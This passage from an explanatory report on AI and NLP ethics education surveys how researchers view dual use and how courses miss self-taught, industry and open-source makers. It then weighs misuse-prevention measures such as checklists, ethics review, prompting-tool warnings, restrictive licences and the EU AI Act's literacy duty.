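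### What researchers say about misuse

From April to June 2022, Kaffee and colleagues advertised an anonymous questionnaire on Twitter, Reddit and professional mailing lists. Of the 256 people who started it, 48 finished. Thirty of the 48 worked in academia, and PhD students were the largest group. Nearly all worked in Europe or North America, while three worked in Asia and one in Africa.

| Answer | Share |
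|---|---|
| Dual use is somewhat or very important to my research | 77% |
| I think about it often or always | 46% |
| I take no steps to prevent misuse of my work | 31.8% |
| I feel positive about my institution's support | 37.5% |

The most common precaution, which 22.7% mentioned, was choosing tasks that seemed hard to misuse, but nobody described a method for recognising them. One respondent hoped that niche tasks wouldn't generalise into something harmful, which seems less likely now that one general-purpose model can do thousands of niche tasks. Respondents mostly considered misuse while developing ideas and writing papers, and less often after submission or publication, when other people could already obtain the artefacts.

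These figures probably overstate how much the field cares about dual use. As Kaffee and colleagues acknowledge, people interested in misuse were more likely to finish a survey with that topic in its name, though the sample did include some opponents, one of whom wrote, "Please don't ruin science." Most of the 208 people who dropped out had answered little beyond the opening questions about themselves, so their views are unknown. If none of them thought about dual use often, which is an extreme assumption, the share who did would fall from 46% to 9%. With only 48 responses, the 46% also has a margin of error of about 14 points.

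For *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), Michael, Holtzman and colleagues surveyed a larger group in May and June of the same year. They analysed answers from 327 people who had co-written at least two papers at ACL venues in the previous three years, about 5% of everyone who qualified. Of these, 59% agreed, at least weakly, that it is unethical to build and publicly release a system that people can easily use to cause harm. Agreement was 74% among women and 53% among men.

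Agreement was therefore far from universal, even in a survey that wasn't specifically about ethics. But the statement combines building a system with releasing it and doesn't define "easily", so someone who disagreed may still be careful about what they publish. Michael and colleagues admit that the statement is vague. In the same survey, 48% agreed that it is inherently unethical to build systems that predict traits such as sexual orientation, the question raised by the classroom case of the LGBTQ classifier.

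Both surveys ended before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and both mainly reached researchers. Kaffee and colleagues' sample includes few of the people they had in mind when they described the limits of education.

### How reach shrinks

A course might influence only a small share of the people who make language technology. Suppose, using invented figures, that 100 people build language tools. Of these, 60 have a relevant degree, 24 of the 60 encountered dual use during that degree, and 12 of the 24 apply what they learned. Each step excludes only about half of the remaining people, but together the steps exclude 88 of the 100.

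| Situation | Makers | Relevant degree | Met dual use | Apply it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 60 | 24 | 12 |
| Every relevant degree covers dual use | 100 | 60 | 60 | 30 |
| Everyone who met it applies it | 100 | 60 | 24 | 24 |
| Both improvements | 100 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Starting point, plus 100 makers without a degree | 200 | 60 | 24 | 12 |

Covering dual use in every degree would help more than perfecting the existing classes, because 36 people with degrees were never taught the subject and only 12 learned about it without applying it. But even perfect teaching in every department would miss the 40 makers in 100 who have no degree. The last row may be the most realistic, since building a language tool no longer requires a degree. In that row, the same 12 people apply what they learned, but they make up 6% of all makers instead of 12%.

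The calculation counts a hobbyist and the designer of a chatbot with a million users as one maker each. It also doesn't distinguish between the reasons why courses miss people.

### People without a computing degree

In a 2021 survey, JetBrains, which makes programming tools, asked software developers what had enabled their first big step into the job. Formal education and personal effort were each credited by 60%, so at least 20% credited both. The 40% who did not credit formal education are only a rough guide to how many makers of language technology are self-taught, because some may have a degree that they found useless and the question covered all kinds of developers.

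Developers also keep learning after they start work. Stack Overflow's *Continuous learning drives long-term success* (2025) reports that 69% of respondents to the programming site's annual survey had learned new techniques or languages in the past year, and about 36% had learned about programming with AI. Technical documentation was still their most-used source, ahead of AI tools and videos. In a smaller survey, reported in Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026), only 1% used AI alone, while 58% combined it with documentation. This suggests that a self-taught developer is more likely to see a warning about misuse in a tool's documentation than in a lecture.

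Doctors, lawyers, designers and other specialists from outside computing also build or shape language tools, and they may know more about ethics than computing graduates do. Madaio, Kapania and colleagues (2024), in *Learning about Responsible AI On-The-Job*, interviewed people who worked on AI products or taught colleagues about the products' risks. Several had learned ethics through medicine, design, social psychology or the philosophy of technology, but few had learned about it in computer science courses.

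Specialists more often lack knowledge of how the systems fail. A doctor who adapts a chatbot with patients' letters will know about consent, but may not know that the chatbot could later repeat passages from those letters to a stranger. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies. In several of them, designers and policy staff found generative systems more opaque than earlier ones and needed more technical knowledge to judge them. A course for specialists would need to spend less time on why harm matters and more on what the technology can do.

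### People who adapt a model or have AI write the tool

People can make language tools without knowing much about NLP. Some download a published model and train it further on their own examples. Others describe the tool they want to an AI system, which writes the program. For example, a shopkeeper who asks an AI system for a program that sorts complaints by how angry they sound has made a language classifier, perhaps without having heard of NLP.

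These makers may not see the choices they inherit. Deng and colleagues report that companies using pre-trained models know less about how others collected and labelled the data, and have less control over it. Students at Saarland University learn that further training can also accidentally weaken a model's safety. The students at King Saud University, who had AI write their code, had a teacher who asked what it did, but the shopkeeper has nobody to ask which errors the program makes or whose complaints it misreads.

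It is hard to say how many makers of language technology formal training misses. Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025), based on a survey of more than 49,000 people, reports that use of AI tools was rising while trust in them was falling. But Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) cautions that respondents choose to take part, and that Stack Overflow promotes the survey mainly on its own website, blog and email list. A shopkeeper who builds a language tool would probably never see it. The Our World in Data series also covers only professional developers, which in 2026 meant people who create code as a primary part of their job. Surveys of developers can therefore show how AI changes the work of people who already program, but not how many others have started building tools.

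*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) examines one result of easy adaptation, the rise of accessible tools for making deepfake images of people without their consent. People can imitate someone's writing in a similar way, using a collection of emails instead of photographs.

### People who trained too early

Many experienced researchers finished their degrees before anyone proposed teaching dual use in NLP. About 80% of the respondents to Michael and colleagues' survey had published their first NLP research by 2019, the year before Bender and colleagues' tutorial. Faculty and senior managers made up 41% of the respondents, so many of those who missed this teaching were supervising students or staff.

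Some of the makers whom formal training missed will have learned about misuse in other ways, and a few helped to create the teaching. But when Fort and Couillault surveyed the field in 2015, most respondents knew of no ethics class in the curricula around them. Madaio and colleagues cite an analysis of nearly 200 AI and machine learning courses, in which the few that mentioned ethics covered it in the last weeks, "as time allows".

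This group will shrink as people retire, but slowly. Someone who finished a PhD at 30 in 2015 may still be choosing research projects in 2050. Departments that improve only their degree courses therefore miss many of the people who decide what their graduates will work on.

### People whose employers decide

A graduate who can foresee misuse may still have no say over a product. Companies usually call work on preventing harm from AI use "responsible AI". More than 120 of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed mention that companies often give this work a lower priority than other AI development. Staff who do it work within the product team's timetable and budget, which may leave time for only a superficial check. The work is even harder at start-ups, which are struggling to survive and rarely have anyone dedicated to it.

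Studies before 2022 often found developers who had never thought of fairness or transparency as relevant to their jobs, while recent studies find far more awareness. One researcher interviewed the same 26 people in 2020 and 2023, and they thought AI ethics had come to matter more. But more than 120 studies found that even staff whose job includes responsible AI often lacked the necessary expertise or training.

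Most of this evidence comes from interviews, and only two of the 161 papers reported controlled experiments. The review also deals mainly with fairness, explanation and documentation, so it is more informative about inadvertent harm than about malicious reuse. For example, an employee could get a depression detector through every fairness check without asking whether an insurer might buy it.

Workplace rules can ensure that people check for harms without making them curious. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) describes practitioners who completed their companies' compulsory harm assessments and found them bureaucratic. Some identified only superficial harms, and one asked, "Okay, is this the end of it?" Others in the study had only a vague idea of responsible AI and didn't realise how much they were missing.

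Employees may also see harmful uses as too distant from their own work. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis*, the study of how students look for jobs, summarises research on software engineers who thought the consequences of their work lay many steps away. Those who did see a problem often lacked the power to address it, especially when it concerned how customers used the technology rather than how it was designed. Malicious reuse is a problem of this kind, so lessons about it may be the hardest to apply at work.

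### How people learn on the job

Madaio and colleagues interviewed 40 people in 16 organisations, of whom 16 worked on AI products and 24 had created training or teaching materials on responsible AI for practitioners. Most had learned about responsible AI at work, mainly by looking for material themselves. They read research papers and books on algorithmic bias, took online courses, and followed people on social media. One product manager first encountered the issue when artists protested on Instagram that the portrait app Lensa used a model trained on their work without consent.

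This kind of learning depends on knowing what to look for. An employee at one company suspected that newcomers might not find its internal materials, because colleagues had used several names for the subject over the years, including "fairness" and "human-centered ML". The term "dual use" poses the same problem, as the Japanese biology survey showed, and someone worried about an insurer buying their detector may not think to search for it. Interviewees also worried about the quality of what they found, and social media mostly shows whichever scandal people are sharing that week.

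Formal training at work had its own weaknesses. Much of it taught people to calculate fairness metrics, use software toolkits or follow the company's review process. One trainer had learners reproduce a paper on removing gender bias from word embeddings, but feared they would conclude that linear algebra could solve gender bias. Another said a colleague had found that employees knew their company had AI principles but couldn't name one. Employers wanted short training that could reach thousands of people, while the trainers preferred small groups with a live instructor.

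People also found it hard to use what they had learned. Some didn't know how to start a conversation about potential harm or how to justify the work to managers. Students could practise these conversations in class, with one of them playing a manager with a deadline, in addition to the role plays with insurers and regulators.

The study probably gives a favourable picture, because all 16 practitioners already had some experience with responsible AI and many had sought out information themselves. *Using Case Studies to Teach Responsible AI to Industry Practitioners*, a paper on workshops developed with Meta, also reports a persistent shortage of teaching resources and effective methods for this audience.

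### The deepfake project

Volunteers who publish free software have no employer to overrule them, but they have little control over their users. Widder, Nafus and colleagues (2022), in *Limits and Possibilities for “Ethical AI” in Open Source*, interviewed eleven people involved in a project that makes software for putting one person's face on another's body in a video. The interviewees had a median of seven years' experience in programming but only two in AI. The software processes images, but people share language models in much the same way, by publishing files that anyone can download and change.

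The project's leaders had clearly foreseen misuse. They had posted a public statement against making videos without consent, and they banned people who asked for help with pornography. But they thought, for several reasons, that they could do little more.

The first was the licence under which the leaders had published their code. It let anyone use the code for any purpose, a principle that the free software movement calls "Freedom 0". One contributor said that changing this would have meant rewriting the program, and a moderator thought that closing the project would kill it. Others opposed a built-in pornography filter because anyone who could read the code could remove the filter. One leader expected someone to publish a copy without it and users to move to that copy, whose community would have no rules.

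Many interviewees also thought that the technology would spread whatever they did. Some compared the software to paint or Photoshop, arguing that nobody blames the makers of those for an offensive picture. Van Miltenburg encountered the same argument, made about matches and hammers, in the survey on language generation.

The argument against filters is weaker than it seems. One participant pointed out that people who want problematic pornography usually care only about the result, so a restriction would stop many of them, though not a very good programmer. The leader replied that one good programmer could share an unrestricted copy with everybody else. Who is right depends on how easy that copy would be to find and whether anyone would keep it working. But the leaders' own policy was to refuse help, which makes sense only if some users would fail without it, and a filter could probably stop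 people too.

The leaders didn't always enforce their norms either. One sometimes saw from crash reports that people were using the software for pornography, but ignored this because the reports helped to improve the program. The leaders also cared about the project's reputation. One said it would be bothersome if a harmful use went viral with the project's name attached, and the project adopted its public statements after Google removed it from search results and GitHub put it behind a login page.

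Eleven interviews can't represent open-source developers as a whole, and the researchers chose this project because it was unusually willing to discuss ethics. Its leaders complained that a competing project linked directly to a pornography website. The interviews are still useful for teachers because they show that foreseeing misuse is not enough. These developers could have completed most of the classroom exercises on stakeholders and harmful uses. They lacked practice in deciding what to do when they couldn't control their users, which is easiest to decide before choosing a licence.

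Widder and colleagues distinguish harm that comes from how a system is built from harm that comes from how people use it. Open code helps with the first kind because outsiders can find the faults. One interviewee recalled a closed-source face-swapping program whose maker had hidden software in it to mine cryptocurrency on users' computers. But openness also makes harmful uses harder to prevent. A student who publishes a depression detector's code would help others find its errors, but would also make it easier for an insurer to misuse it.

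### People who intend harm

Teaching about dual use assumes that students would rather not cause harm. Someone who wants to expose a dissident or flood a website with fake reviews could attend the same class and come away with better ideas for doing so. The course probably would not change this person's mind, though no study seems to have tested that.

The number of malicious makers is a poor guide to the harm they can do. Widder and colleagues cite a 2019 study that classed 96% of the deepfake videos online as pornography made without consent, although the technology also had artistic and educational uses. Most people who learn to make deepfakes may never make such a video, yet the minority who do could produce most of what circulates. In the example with 100 makers, two malicious people could cause more harm than the other 98, and training the 98 would prevent that harm only if they stopped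 supplying the tools.

### Why courses may still matter

The best argument for teaching the few people who take NLP courses is that developers who never take one still use the libraries, models and instructions they write. Whoever writes a library for building classifiers also sets its defaults, such as whether a missed case of depression counts as much as a false alarm, and many users will never change them.

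In the earlier example, suppose that four of the 12 people who apply what they learned each maintain one tool, and that ten other makers use each tool, with no overlap. Their safer defaults would reach another 40 people, for a total of 52 out of 100. If a quarter of those 40 switched the defaults off, the total would still be 42. Without copying, reaching 30 required full coverage in every degree.

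There is some evidence that people pass on what they know. Many of the trainers Madaio and colleagues interviewed were practitioners who had become informal teachers, and one said that "everybody just started turning to me". For *The Conduit by which Change Happens*, Solyst, Wilcox and Madaio (2025) held workshops with 21 people who teach responsible AI in industry and also found that colleagues learn from one another while working. The users of the deepfake project whom Widder and colleagues interviewed took its leaders' rules seriously.

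But none of this shows that the influential people learned their norms at university. The deepfake project's leaders wrote their rules partly to protect its reputation, and the first widely available version of the face-swapping program came from an anonymous Reddit user. If one of the 88 people whom the teaching failed to reach maintains a popular tool, copying will spread its bad defaults just as easily as good ones. Colleagues also don't always listen. One of Madaio and colleagues' interviewees mentioned team leads who shut everyone down, and another noted that people in technical jobs learn from those who have been there for decades, many of whom trained before anyone taught this subject.

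The argument from copying therefore supports giving priority to students who are about to publish a model, data set or library, because their decisions will affect people who never take a course. A department with too few teachers could start with them.

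## What can reach the people whom courses miss?

Kaffee and colleagues discuss ethics review and checklists as well as teaching. Others have proposed training at work, warnings inside AI tools, restrictive licences and a legal duty to educate staff. Checklists and review mainly reach people who publish research, many of whom could also have taken a course. Employees, hobbyists and people such as a shopkeeper using an AI-written program depend on the other proposals, most of which are newer and less tested.

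### Eight questions for researchers

Kaffee and colleagues based a short checklist on the harms that respondents described in their 2022 survey. They kept surveillance, military use, oppression and manipulation, but left out crime, which they thought too broad, and plagiarism, which affects only some areas of NLP. The table paraphrases their eight questions and answers them for a student who has trained a depression detector on forum posts and wants to publish it.

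| Question | The student's answer |
|---|---|
| Have you stated what your artefacts are for? | Yes, to suggest sources of help to the user |
| Could companies or governments use them for surveillance? | Yes, an insurer or a school could scan people's posts |
| Could anyone use them for military purposes? | Yes, an army could look for enemy soldiers with low morale |
| Could anyone use them to harm or oppress people? | Yes, a bully could find out when a victim is at a low point |
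| Could anyone use them to manipulate people? | Yes, a campaign could target people when they feel hopeless |
| Have you used your institution's help, or other help, to limit misuse? | Not yet |
| Has your institution given you ethics training that covered misuse? | Yes, if the student's course covered it |
| Has your institution's ethics board reviewed the artefacts for dual use and approved them? | Probably not, since boards mostly consider the people who supply the data |

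The checklist could help a student who had thought only of the insurer, because the student must now consider the army and the campaign too. It also covers the insurer more clearly than Kaffee and colleagues' own definition of dual use, which depends on malice. But none of its questions is about how likely or serious a misuse would be, or what the student has changed because of it. A teacher could fix this by having students add a sentence after every yes, stating who would misuse the work and what would make the misuse harder.

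Kaffee and colleagues intended the first question to bring out all of a researcher's concerns, but its wording covers only intended use, so the student can answer it without mentioning any danger. The last two questions assume that the researcher belongs to an institution with training and an ethics board. A self-taught developer could only answer no to both. The checklist is voluntary, and no study seems to have tested whether people who use it foresee more misuse.

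### Does a checklist help people think?

Bender and colleagues advised against treating ethics as a checklist. They suggest that students ask open-ended questions about whom a system will affect and how, and about what they need to learn to deploy it safely. According to Kaffee and colleagues, Widder and Nafus (2023) criticise ethics checklists for treating software as a set of separate modules and shifting responsibility away from its creator. For example, a developer could complete the checklist for one component and pass it on without anyone considering what the whole system does.

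Kaffee and colleagues reply that a checklist can only start a conversation, but it helps researchers new to the subject. They cite evidence from medicine that simple checklists reduce human error. They also cite a conclusion from research on fairness checklists, that a checklist should formalise what people already do informally.

Both arguments are weaker for dual use. A checklist reminds a surgical team to count the instruments, which they already know they have to do, but a reminder doesn't help a researcher who has never thought of the insurer. Nearly a third of the people in Kaffee and colleagues' survey took no steps against misuse, so many researchers have no informal practice to formalise. Still, a newcomer is better off with four kinds of misuse to consider than with none. The reply holds if people keep discussing misuse after filling in the form.

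### The checklist that researchers have to complete

Anyone who submits a paper through ACL Rolling Review, the system that handles reviewing for the ACL's main conferences, must complete the Responsible NLP Research Checklist, which the Groningen students used to examine ethics statements. Its 18 questions cover limitations, risks, artefacts, experiments, human participants and AI assistants. They do not include Kaffee and colleagues' questions, though they cover some of the same topics.

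One question is whether the paper discusses potential risks. The guidance mentions disinformation, fake profiles and surveillance, and uses "dual use" very broadly. Researchers should consider what happens when the technology works, when it gives wrong results, and when someone misuses it. The student with the depression detector would therefore have to think about false alarms as well as insurers. Other questions cover the intended use of artefacts and whether an ethics board approved the data collection. According to the guidance, researchers with such approval still need to discuss the effects on society.

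Editors reject papers without review if researchers systematically fail to explain their answers on the Responsible NLP Checklist. But a justified "no" is acceptable, and according to the guidance, many papers will be foundational research with no particular application. Since EMNLP 2025, ACL conferences have also published the completed checklist with each accepted paper, according to ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025).

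Publishing the completed checklists made it possible to check how carefully people fill them in. *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (Jinnath and Zhao, 2026) analysed 73,922 answers from 3,214 papers. In the main track, 53% of researchers set aside the question about risks. Of 2,074 explanations for answering no, 44.9% had ten words or fewer, including 213 that were blank. About 6% of the checklists contradicted themselves.

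Jinnath and Zhao's interpretation is somewhat harsh. They regard ignoring risks as a breach of the code of ethics, but the ACL accepts in its guidance that some papers have little to discuss. Word count is also a crude test, since "the data contain no personal information" is a complete explanation in six words. However, some researchers who said yes pointed to a section that covered only technical limitations, so the share of papers with a real discussion of risks is probably below 47%.

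Researchers also have a reason to answer yes. Jinnath and Zhao describe an earlier study of 10,405 submissions, in which papers with more yes answers were more likely to be accepted. Some researchers in that study gave the same answer to every question. They recommend a minimum length for explanations and closer scrutiny of risks. Closer scrutiny needs reviewers, but it seems more promising because a language model could easily lengthen an explanation.

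### Review by someone else

Reviewers can notice a misuse that the researcher didn't think of. At Stanford University, Michael Bernstein and colleagues (2021) created an Ethics and Society Review because existing review boards protect research subjects rather than society at large. Applicants to one of the university's AI funding programmes write a short statement about their project's risks to society and how they will reduce them. A panel from several disciplines comments on the statement and can discuss it with the applicants. Applicants don't receive the money until they have completed the process.

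The panel considered 41 proposals in its first year, and dual use was among the problems it raised most often. The definition of dual use that Kaffee and colleagues quote includes technology "being co-opted for nefarious purposes". Of the researchers who answered a survey, 58% felt that the review had influenced their project's design, and all were willing to go through it again. These are the opinions of people who wanted funding from the same programme, and there was no comparison group. But the review comes at a good time, since the biologists whom Greene and colleagues surveyed found the risk of releasing information easiest to deal with at the design stage.

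This review reaches only researchers who apply for the money, though other funders could copy it. Kaffee and colleagues suggest that reviewers could also consider misuse when they read preregistrations, the study plans that some machine learning researchers already publish before they begin.

Conference reviewers see a project much later. The organisers of the 2021 conference of the ACL's North American chapter, NAACL, had mainly educational goals and accepted that they couldn't predict or prevent every harm. The questions for the conference's ethics reviewers included whether a paper addresses harm from misuse and whether it describes how people would use the technology in practice (Bender, 2024).

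Today, ethics chairs identify papers with possible problems, find qualified reviewers and advise the organisers, according to the ACL's *Ethics Chair Handbook*. In its *Ethical Review Recommendations*, the ACL Ethics Committee states that ordinary reviewers may also recommend rejection on ethical grounds, and hopes that ethics will become part of standard reviewing. It also advises conferences to apply the same rules to student, industry and workshop papers, so the process reaches some company researchers.

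The committee says on its *Reviewers* page that it is "sorely lacking" people to do the work. It offers case studies and simulated reviewing so that more researchers can learn to do it. *Navigating Ethical Challenges in NLP* (Benotti, Ducel and Fort, 2025) describes a tutorial for the ACL's 2025 conference on when to refer a paper for ethics review and how to write an ethical considerations section.

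Rejecting a paper can't do much to stop misuse, because the researchers can still post it and the model online, as with the dissenters' ciphers. Reviewing probably does more good by teaching researchers and reviewers what to look for. If so, its effects should show up in later projects, but no study seems to have followed researchers long enough to find out.

### The ACL's request to its interest groups

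Before October 2024, Vera Demberg, the ACL executive board member responsible for special interest groups, asked each group what harms its technology could cause, how it could raise awareness of them, which research topics were ethically or legally out of bounds, and which regulations applied. Van Miltenburg turned these questions into the language-generation group's survey.

The respondents listed harms including fraud with personalised messages, impersonation, large-scale disinformation and the loss of creative jobs. Seven people thought some topics were out of bounds, such as imitating the style of writers whose work is under copyright, encouraging attachment to AI companions, and military applications. Van Miltenburg replies that there can be good reasons to study each. For example, someone who wants to protect users from unhealthy attachment has to study how it develops.

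The survey received only 23 replies, too few to show what the group as a whole thinks. Respondents' practical suggestions are more useful, such as a conference track on ethics, online seminars, and shared research tasks to reduce particular harms. Respondents also pointed out that regulations are often hard to understand, so telling people that they exist isn't enough. They added that members who work in industry may have no ethics board, so a conference that required approval would have to give them a way to get it.

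Members did not have to answer, and the ACL is not obliged to act on the results. The report left open whether the group's small board should take on the work or the ACL should lead. According to the ACL's *2025Q1 Reports* (2025), the ethics committee had set up a new website and prepared its tutorial by early 2025. These would help with awareness, but there is no sign that the request prompted them.

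### Training at work

An employer can require training even for people who graduated decades ago. But the study *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* suggests that providing it is not enough. Its researchers spent about 22 hours observing meetings and talking to staff at one technology organisation in 2023. A governance team there had prepared templates, workflows and training modules on responsible AI, but many data scientists didn't see why these mattered for their work. One developer would use the assessment templates only if the organisation made them compulsory. Another team filled them in afterwards to satisfy clients.

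The researchers then tried to interest such staff with short stories that a language model wrote about the staff's own products. In one, a program that schedules lift repairs keeps postponing maintenance of the accessible lift because hardly anyone uses it. The lift eventually breaks down, trapping the one employee who depends on it. The researchers chose stories that were concrete, severe, surprising and relevant to the product, because they thought staff had become used to well-known scandals. Newspaper articles may therefore work less well at a company than in Fort's seminars.

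In a test with 29 practitioners, those who read these stories spent about ten times as long identifying harms as those who read plainer ones, and named about five times as many new categories of harm. This is more encouraging than the experiment in which reading a code of ethics did not change engineers' decisions, though the two studies measured different things. The researchers did not observe whether anyone changed a product. Severe and surprising stories may also describe unlikely events, so staff would still need to judge which harms deserve attention.

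### Warnings while someone writes a prompt

Many people with no background in computing now build AI applications by writing prompts, which are instructions to a language model. *Farsight* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that warns them about possible harms as they write. A symbol shows how risky the application may be. Clicking it opens a list of news articles about similar incidents and possible uses and harms that a language model has suggested. The user can then explore and edit a diagram of uses, stakeholders and harms.

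Before building the tool, Wang and colleagues talked to ten Google employees who wrote prompts. Three of the four with expertise in responsible AI normally thought about harm while writing them, but none of the six without that expertise did.

The researchers then tested Farsight on 42 people, in three groups of 14. Participants first had ten minutes to list the possible harms of a program that shortens emails. Next, each group looked for harms that a classifier of toxic comments might cause. One group used Farsight, another used a simpler version called Farsight Lite, and the third used an existing written guide. Finally, everyone had ten minutes without help to list the possible harms of a program that summarises articles.

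| Tool used in the middle task | Average change in the number of harms listed without help |
|---|---|
| Farsight | +2.42 |
| Farsight Lite | +3.00 |
| Written guide | −0.14 |

The gains were statistically significant for both versions of Farsight. Wang and colleagues tested each group's change against zero and did not compare the groups directly. The gap is large enough, though, that a direct comparison would probably give the same result. Participants also thought more about misuse after using Farsight than after using the guide.

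Participants listed more harms, but when seven people with experience in responsible AI rated how likely and severe the harms were, neither measure changed significantly. This result is uncertain because the raters hardly agreed. Agreement was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. If experienced raters can't agree on which harms are likely, a beginner with a long list will struggle to choose among them. The study also ended soon after participants used the tool, so it doesn't show whether the habit lasted.

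The *AI LEGO* tool (2025) helps people who are not AI developers spot harmful design choices early in a project. It uses a language model to suggest whom a design could affect. *Responsible Prompting Recommendation* suggests responsible practices to people as they write prompts, and its developers tried it with 20 IT professionals. *RiskLens* (2026) ranks past incidents by their relevance to a particular product, based on the product's technical features, how it operates and who uses it. The RiskLens paper also describes ExploreGen, which suggests possible uses of a technology and classifies each by its risk level under the EU's AI Act.

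Such tools may work less well outside a study. The story experiment's researchers suspect that people who volunteer to test the tools already care about the subject. Wang and colleagues note that people stop paying attention to warnings they see too often, as happens with security alerts.

Installing these tools is optional, so the shopkeeper who asks an AI system to write a program would see a warning only if the system's provider had built one in. Built-in warnings seem the most promising way to reach people who have never heard of NLP, because a few providers could show them to millions of such people. But no published study seems to have tested these warnings on ordinary customers, and providers might worry about annoying them.

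### Conditions on release

Researchers can also attach conditions to a model that apply to anyone who obtains it. Some newer licences for AI models forbid particular uses, unlike the deepfake project's licence. An international group of researchers released the language model BLOOM in 2022 under such a licence, which forbids police, for example, from using the model to predict crimes by profiling people's texts. Anyone who adapts the model has to pass on the same restrictions.

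For the depression detector, the student could choose a licence that forbids its use in insurance and hiring. An insurer could ignore a warning in the documentation, but breaking a licence would expose it to a lawsuit, and large companies usually have lawyers who check licences. To enforce the licence, the student would have to discover what the insurer was doing on its own computers and pay for a lawyer. A licence would do nothing to stop an anonymous bully, so it works best against respectable companies with harmful plans.

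According to the ACL's guidance, some websites prohibit using their data to infer characteristics such as sexual orientation or health. If the forum has such a rule, just training the detector would break it.

Access limits can stop some people before they obtain a model. The ACL's guidance recommends gated release as one way to reduce risk. On Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, owners can require users to give their contact details and accept conditions before downloading. But one person with access can pass the model on to everyone else. In early 2023, Meta gave access to its LLaMA models to researchers who applied, and somebody posted the files online within about a week. Kaffee and colleagues add that access limits keep out people with legitimate purposes.

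Researchers have also tried to build the limit into the model. Kaffee and colleagues cite Peter Henderson and colleagues (2023), who trained a small model to be hard to adapt to a harmful task. In their experiment, the model was hard to adapt to guessing people's gender from their biographies but could still learn to identify their professions. This method would be ideal for the depression detector if it also worked on large models against determined attackers, but the experiment did not show that.

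Websites that host code and models can enforce their own rules, usually after they notice a problem. The deepfake project gives some evidence that enforcement influences people, since its leaders published their statement against misuse after Google and GitHub had acted against the project. A single project can't show whether such rules reduce misuse or just move it to other sites.

### The European duty to educate staff

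Article 4 of the EU's AI Act comes closest to making education compulsory outside universities. Since 2 February 2025, it has applied to providers, who supply AI systems, and deployers, who use them in their work. It originally required both to ensure, as far as they could, "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff (Data Protection Report, 2025) and others who worked with AI on their behalf, including freelancers (DLA Piper, *AI Literacy*, 2025).

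The Act defines AI literacy as including awareness of the harm AI can cause, so misuse is a suitable topic for training. But in fairly general advice from May 2025, summarised by the National Law Review, the European Commission advised companies to make sure staff understand what AI is, how it works, which AI the company uses, and its opportunities and dangers. An employee could learn all of this without considering how a customer might abuse the company's product.

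In November 2025, the European Commission proposed replacing the AI Act's AI literacy duty with measures to encourage training, according to Digital Watch's *AI Act strengthens training rules despite 2025 Digital Omnibus reforms*. The final law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), has been in force since 27 July 2026 and keeps a weaker duty. Providers and deployers must take measures to support the development of AI literacy, but they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. They must still consider people's knowledge and experience, the context in which the AI will be used, and the people on whom it will be used.

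The regulation's two main reasons are that strict obligations did not suit every kind of company and that they created extra work, especially for smaller ones. It also requires the Commission and the member states to help, and the Commission to publish practical examples of how to comply.

The amended duty still covers people whom no course reaches. A shopkeeper who uses an AI-written program to sort customers' complaints is probably a deployer and should help any staff who use it to understand it. The duty does not cover hobbyists who use AI only in private life. But it is now hard to see how anyone could break the rule except by doing nothing. A company could probably comply by showing staff a short video, even if they forgot it within a week. It is too early for evidence on the effects of the new wording, and the old wording applied for less than 18 months.

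The same regulation also directly requires some companies to foresee misuse. It bans AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems intended for this purpose, as well as systems that foreseeably produce such images without much technical modification if the provider has not taken reasonable precautions. Those precautions have to take foreseeable misuse into account, so a provider of face-swapping software could no longer argue that any tool can be misused. The ban concerns images, video, audio and similar material, and no equivalent ban covers a depression detector used by an insurer.

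### The measures compared

The table compares the measures by whom they reach, when they apply, what makes people comply, and what evidence there is that they work.

| Measure | Whom it reaches | When | What compels people | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaffee and colleagues' checklist | Researchers who choose it | From the idea to publication | Nothing | None found |
| ACL checklist | Everyone who submits a paper through ACL Rolling Review | At submission, or earlier if they wish | Rejection without review, and publication of the answers | 53% set aside the question on risks |
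| Stanford's review | Applicants to one funding programme | Before the project starts | No money without it | 58% felt it had influenced their project |
| Conference ethics review | Researchers whose papers raise concerns | After the work is done | Possible rejection | None found on misuse |
| ACL's request to interest groups | Members who answer | At any time | Nothing | 23 replies from one group |
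| Company training | Employees | During work | The employer, if it chooses | Staff at one organisation mostly ignored it; stories held attention better |
| Warnings in prompting tools | People who build AI applications, with or without training | While they write | Nothing, unless the provider builds them in | Two to three more harms listed, but no more likely or severe |
| Licences and access limits | Anyone who obtains the model openly | At download and during use | Lawsuits, refusal of access and platform rules | Mostly single cases, including one leak |
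| EU literacy duty | Staff and others who use AI for an organisation | During work | Law, but with no required level | None yet on the 2026 wording |
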